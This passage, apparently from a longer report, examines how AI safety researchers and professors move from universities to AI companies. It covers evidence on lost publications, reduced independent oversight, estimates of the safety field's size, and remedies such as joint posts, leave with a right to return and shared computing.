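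When a professor leaves for a company, their doctoral students need another advisor. One of Koyejo's doctoral students at Stanford built Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model, before Koyejo went to Meta. As of July, it was unclear whether Koyejo would keep teaching at Stanford. If a professor with six students leaves for good 20 years before retiring, and the university hires nobody else in the same field, about 22 future graduates will not get that training.

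### How much public research is lost

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) provides the best evidence on how publishing and careers affect each other. It uses the job histories of about 150,000 people, obtained by matching researchers who published at 89 computer science conferences with their online professional profiles.

The study tests whether an accepted paper causes people to move, using data from ICLR, a leading AI conference that makes rejected submissions and referees' scores public. Acceptance is close to random for papers that score near the middle. At a similar conference in 2014, a second committee rejected 60% of the papers that the first had accepted. The study follows about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020, and focuses on those who weren't already at one of the top firms.

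Accepted authors still differ from rejected ones on average, so the researchers weighted the rejected authors to make the two groups similar. They estimated each author's probability of acceptance, p, from information such as the referees' scores and the author's age, education and job history. Each rejected author has a weight of p/(1 − p), so someone with a 75% chance of acceptance has a weight of 3, and someone with a 20% chance has a weight of 0.25. The effect of a paper is the change in the accepted group's employment minus the change in the weighted rejected group's.

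An accepted paper raised the chance of moving to a top firm by 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two, though the abstract gives the range as 2 to 6. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, who also became 10 points more likely to join one of the conference's sponsors within three years. The method can't account for differences that don't show up in scores and job histories, such as one author having better contacts, but it is far better than comparing people who publish with people who don't.

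Advisors who want their students to stay in universities face a conflict, because teaching students to publish at the best AI conferences also makes them attractive to companies. Among PhD graduates, each additional AI paper published before graduation was associated with a 9% higher chance of starting at a top firm. AI papers were also associated with a lower chance of a tenure-track post, whereas papers in other areas of computer science were associated with a higher chance of an academic job.

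Researchers publish less after joining top firms. Five years on, they were publishing 46% fewer AI papers and 65% fewer papers in other areas than those who had taken tenure-track posts. From this, Miserocchi and colleagues calculate that about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computer science papers are lost each year, which they call a rough estimate. The true loss is smaller if researchers publish more than usual just before moving to attract a company, and larger if their output would have grown had they stayed. Using different data, Akcigit and colleagues found a 65% drop in all papers.

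These results apply only partly to safety graduates. The "top firms" are Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The data end in 2023, and most of the papers predate large language models. The study also doesn't count the blog posts in which safety teams publish some of their work.

Even if a safety researcher did publish 46% fewer papers after joining a lab, the public could come out even if each paper were more useful. The break-even point is:

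1 / (1 − 0.46) = 1.85

A paper from the lab would have to be worth nearly twice as much as one from a university. That is plausible for research that needs an unreleased model, but much less plausible for theory or work on small public models.

Evidence is mixed on whether researchers produce better work after moving to industry. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who moved to top firms produced more highly cited AI papers but fewer highly cited papers in other areas, and became 10 percentage points less likely to publish anything that others cite. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* found that research tends to become less novel and have less impact after the move. Part of the disagreement may come from what each study counts, since a researcher can write one highly cited AI paper and little else.

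Companies also choose which results to publish, which a count of papers can't show. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fundraising group backed by Anthropic, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new technology employers wouldn't let them publish. He didn't name the companies, so nobody can check the story, but his group's funding gives him no obvious reason to invent it. If labs hold back the safety results that embarrass them most, the public loses more than it would if the same number of papers were withheld at random.

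### Who can still check the companies

Governments and journalists need people who understand AI and can say when a company is wrong. Chandar and Frazier turned down the labs mainly because they worried that such people were becoming scarce.

The best-documented cases come from economics and policy. Since May, Google and Anthropic have hired three leading economists who study the effect of AI on jobs. Molly Kinder, a former Brookings Institution researcher, expects them to push to make more data public, but thinks it will be a loss if they can't speak freely, because few experts know the technology this well and have the public's trust. Jones, one of the three economists, also joined a Federal Reserve task force on AI in July, where Anthropic says he serves as an independent expert.

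People in AI policy have made similar moves. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined a California working group on the most advanced AI models in 2024. In January he became a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, and he has since left it to work for the company, according to Social Science Space (2026). In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes moving from a major funder of safety research to a job helping to design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Carlsmith showed the essay to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, which is normal for an employee but wouldn't be required of a professor, and stressed that the views in it were personal.

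People who stay in universities may also censor themselves. Casper says that most of the people on his old floor at MIT have a possible future at Anthropic in mind, and he thinks this narrows the research they do and the policies they recommend. In May he announced that he would never work for a big technology company. A friend who works in Congress had claimed that lawmakers prefer experts with some connection to industry. If the friend is right, safety researchers who stay independent may have less influence on lawmakers than those who move to a lab.

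Casper would still accept an AI company's money through a third party, partly because federal science funding has become uncertain. A professor who relies on such money is freer than the company's employees but could still lose the funding.

Peer review (the checking of papers by other researchers) faces the same difficulty. More than 45% of papers at AI conferences now have at least one author from industry, and conferences draw their reviewers from the people who write papers. Reviewers from one company may judge a rival's work well, but many of the labs' most important claims about safety appear in reports that no conference reviews, so METR, the government institutes and a few professors have to check them. Losing even a handful of these people to the labs could therefore matter more than one would expect from the national figures.

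People outside AI companies sometimes know at least as much as people inside them, because some of the harm AI does can be studied only where people use it. Pamela Mishkin, who led economic research at OpenAI for a time and left in May, found that she couldn't tell from data on ChatGPT use whether a worker was about to be replaced, but could tell by watching a company redesign its work.

Universities are also hiring philosophers who specialise in AI. *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* (Palmer, 2026) reports that demand for them is growing fast in an otherwise bleak job market for the humanities. These philosophers can advise governments on what AI systems should be allowed to do, but few could test whether a lab's monitoring works.

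### Organisations that graduates started

Some graduates found or lead safety nonprofits rather than join companies. CHAI lists Adam Gleave, a doctoral student there from 2017 to 2023, as the founder of FAR.AI, which he started with Scott Emmons, another former student. Dan Hendrycks leads the Center for AI Safety. These three are among the 17 doctoral students who have left CHAI, and the same number have become professors.

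A founder can affect the field faster than a new professor can, since a nonprofit can hire experienced people in its first year. One 2025 count found 67 active technical safety organisations, with an average of nine full-time staff. Most of those people would have found other safety work, so founding an organisation of that size adds fewer than nine researchers to the field. The gain comes from employing people who would otherwise have left the field and from pursuing projects that no existing employer wanted.

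Safety nonprofits also support universities. The Center for AI Safety provides a computing cluster, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative employs Russell's assistant at CHAI. But these groups can't award doctorates, so they can't replace the advisors they hire away.

People without PhDs also start organisations. MATS, a programme that lasts months instead of years, reports that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have started one. The share at CHAI is higher, at 3 in 17, but that is far too few people to show that a doctorate makes people better founders.

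The number of people who found safety organisations may depend on who stays at universities to teach. According to Miserocchi and colleagues, Gofman and Jin found that when AI professors leave for companies, students at their universities start fewer businesses. If the same is true of nonprofits, losing advisors could lead to fewer new safety organisations several years later.

### How many people work on AI safety

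*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), the most detailed public count, estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on related work such as policy and advocacy. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. The author made an informed guess for each organisation based on its staff page, LinkedIn and publications.

| Group | Estimate | Date | Method |
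|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety, all employers | About 600 | 2025 | Staff pages, LinkedIn, publications and judgement |
| Policy, advocacy and other work | About 500 | 2025 | Same |
| Google DeepMind's safety staff | 30, or more than 40 | 2025 | Same; the higher figure is a reader's |
| Safety staff at AI companies | Perhaps a few hundred | March 2026 | A columnist's rough estimate |
| Nonprofits, government and universities separately | No published total found | – | – |

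The count sorts organisations by research topic, so it doesn't give totals for each kind of employer. The figure for companies comes from *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), which suggests that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. A large airliner seats roughly 250 to 400 people. The two estimates define safety work differently, and neither is precise enough to establish that around half of technical safety researchers work at companies.

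Readers found several problems with the 2025 count. One said that it leaves out dozens of organisations that do at least some safety work. It includes only teams that work on safety full-time, which may leave out many people at large labs. It also uses each organisation's present staff numbers for every year since its founding, so its figures for earlier years are too high and its growth rate of 21% is probably too low. Another reader noticed that each new version of the count raises the figures for past years, and suggested that the true total may be 50–100% higher, which would mean between 900 and 1,200 technical researchers in 2025.

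Whatever the total, newcomers greatly outnumber experienced researchers. By one estimate from spring 2026, between 2,000 and 2,500 people would complete AI safety fellowships in 2026, more than three for each technical researcher in the 2025 count. Employers report a shortage of senior people to supervise junior ones, as the calculation about professors predicts. A new PhD who can run projects without supervision is valuable in any of these jobs, especially if they also mentor others.

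No survey of safety researchers' nationality seems to exist. The nearest substitute is Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, which used AI tools to trace more than 10,000 authors of papers at NeurIPS 2025, the largest AI conference. It defines origin as the country of a person's first degree:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Took first degree there, 2025 | 57% | 13% |
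| Worked there, 2022 | 27% | 46% |
| Worked there, 2025 | 41% | 34% |

Of the NeurIPS researchers with first degrees from China, 69% now work in China, up from 57% in 2022. American safety groups recruit from the same pool, so they may get fewer Chinese applicants than before. But the safety field could look very different from NeurIPS as a whole. CHAI, for example, draws many of its doctoral students from MIT. A count that relies on English-language staff pages will also probably miss many safety researchers in China.

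Graduates' choices may also be separating men and women into different types of employer. In the ICLR study, an accepted paper raised female students' chances of getting a tenure-track post but not of joining a top firm, and the reverse was true for male students. If the same pattern holds for safety students, university groups will become more female over time while company teams stay mostly male. The study doesn't explain the difference, which could come from students' preferences or from how companies recruit.

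AI companies are hiring people from a wider range of subjects to work on safety. OpenAI's safety division has hired a mathematician, and Anthropic has hired Carlsmith, a philosopher. Graduates with a computer science PhD in safety will increasingly compete with people who have an outstanding record in another subject and learn about safety on the job.

### Is there a drain?

Over the long run, computer scientists have certainly moved towards companies. Miserocchi and colleagues looked at PhD graduates three years after the degree:

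| Year of PhD | In academia | On the tenure track | At one of six top firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 61% | 26% | 5% |
| 2020 | 47% | 15% | 11% |

The shift was, if anything, slightly sharper among graduates of the 50 best departments, so companies weren't just hiring people whom universities didn't want.

The trend since then has been less clear. More new AI PhDs have recently taken academic jobs, which is hard to call a drain from academia, though most of those jobs aren't on the tenure track. In computing as a whole, academia's share fell again in 2025.

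Universities can attract more new PhD graduates and still lose some of the professors who would have supervised students. Losing a professor is a more serious problem for AI safety than losing a recent graduate, because a department can hire another postdoc within months, but an advisor takes a decade or more to train.

### Attempts to keep people in universities

The oldest remedy is the joint post, in which a professor keeps teaching while working part-time for a company. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta often allowed this for established academics before ChatGPT was released. Professors disagree about whether it still happens as often. A joint post lets students keep their advisor and gives the advisor access to strong models, but it doesn't solve the problem of independence, because the company still pays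 the professor.

Leave with a right to return is now common. At least five of the nine professors on the 2026 list have kept their posts this way. Gonzalez says professors on leave should ideally learn things in industry that they could not learn at a university, then come back and teach them to students, but he doubts that most will return. Universities usually limit such leave to a year or two, so the choices of the 2026 group should be known by about the end of 2028. A professor with six students and 20 years left to work would train about two fewer graduates by leaving for two years, compared with 22 fewer by leaving for good. An offer that persuaded one in four such professors to return would therefore mean about five more graduates for each professor who leaves.

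Shared computing addresses the reason Dragan gave for going to Google DeepMind. The Center for AI Safety's cluster is the clearest example in this field, but no published study shows that it has kept anyone in a university. It also can't close the gap between universities and the largest companies. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on building AI in 2025, according to Schneier on Security, and may spend $650 billion this year. A shared cluster is most useful to students who need a moderate amount of computing power, such as those doing interpretability research on public models.

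Some advisors try to choose students who will stay. The Information reported that Naomi Saphra, shortly before becoming a professor at Boston University, planned to consider both applicants' qualifications and the chance that they would soon leave for a company. An advisor with one place to fill has good reason to do this, but the ICLR study suggests that students with accepted AI papers are the most likely to leave, so an advisor who avoids likely leavers may also turn away the strongest applicants. Screening could also teach applicants to hide an interest in working at a lab.

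The Future of Life Institute's pledge about frontier labs is the only remedy here that penalizes leaving, and it is too recent to have shown any effect. No published study compares people who were offered any of these remedies with similar people who weren't. Universities could produce such a comparison cheaply by recording who asks for leave, on what terms, and where they are three years later.
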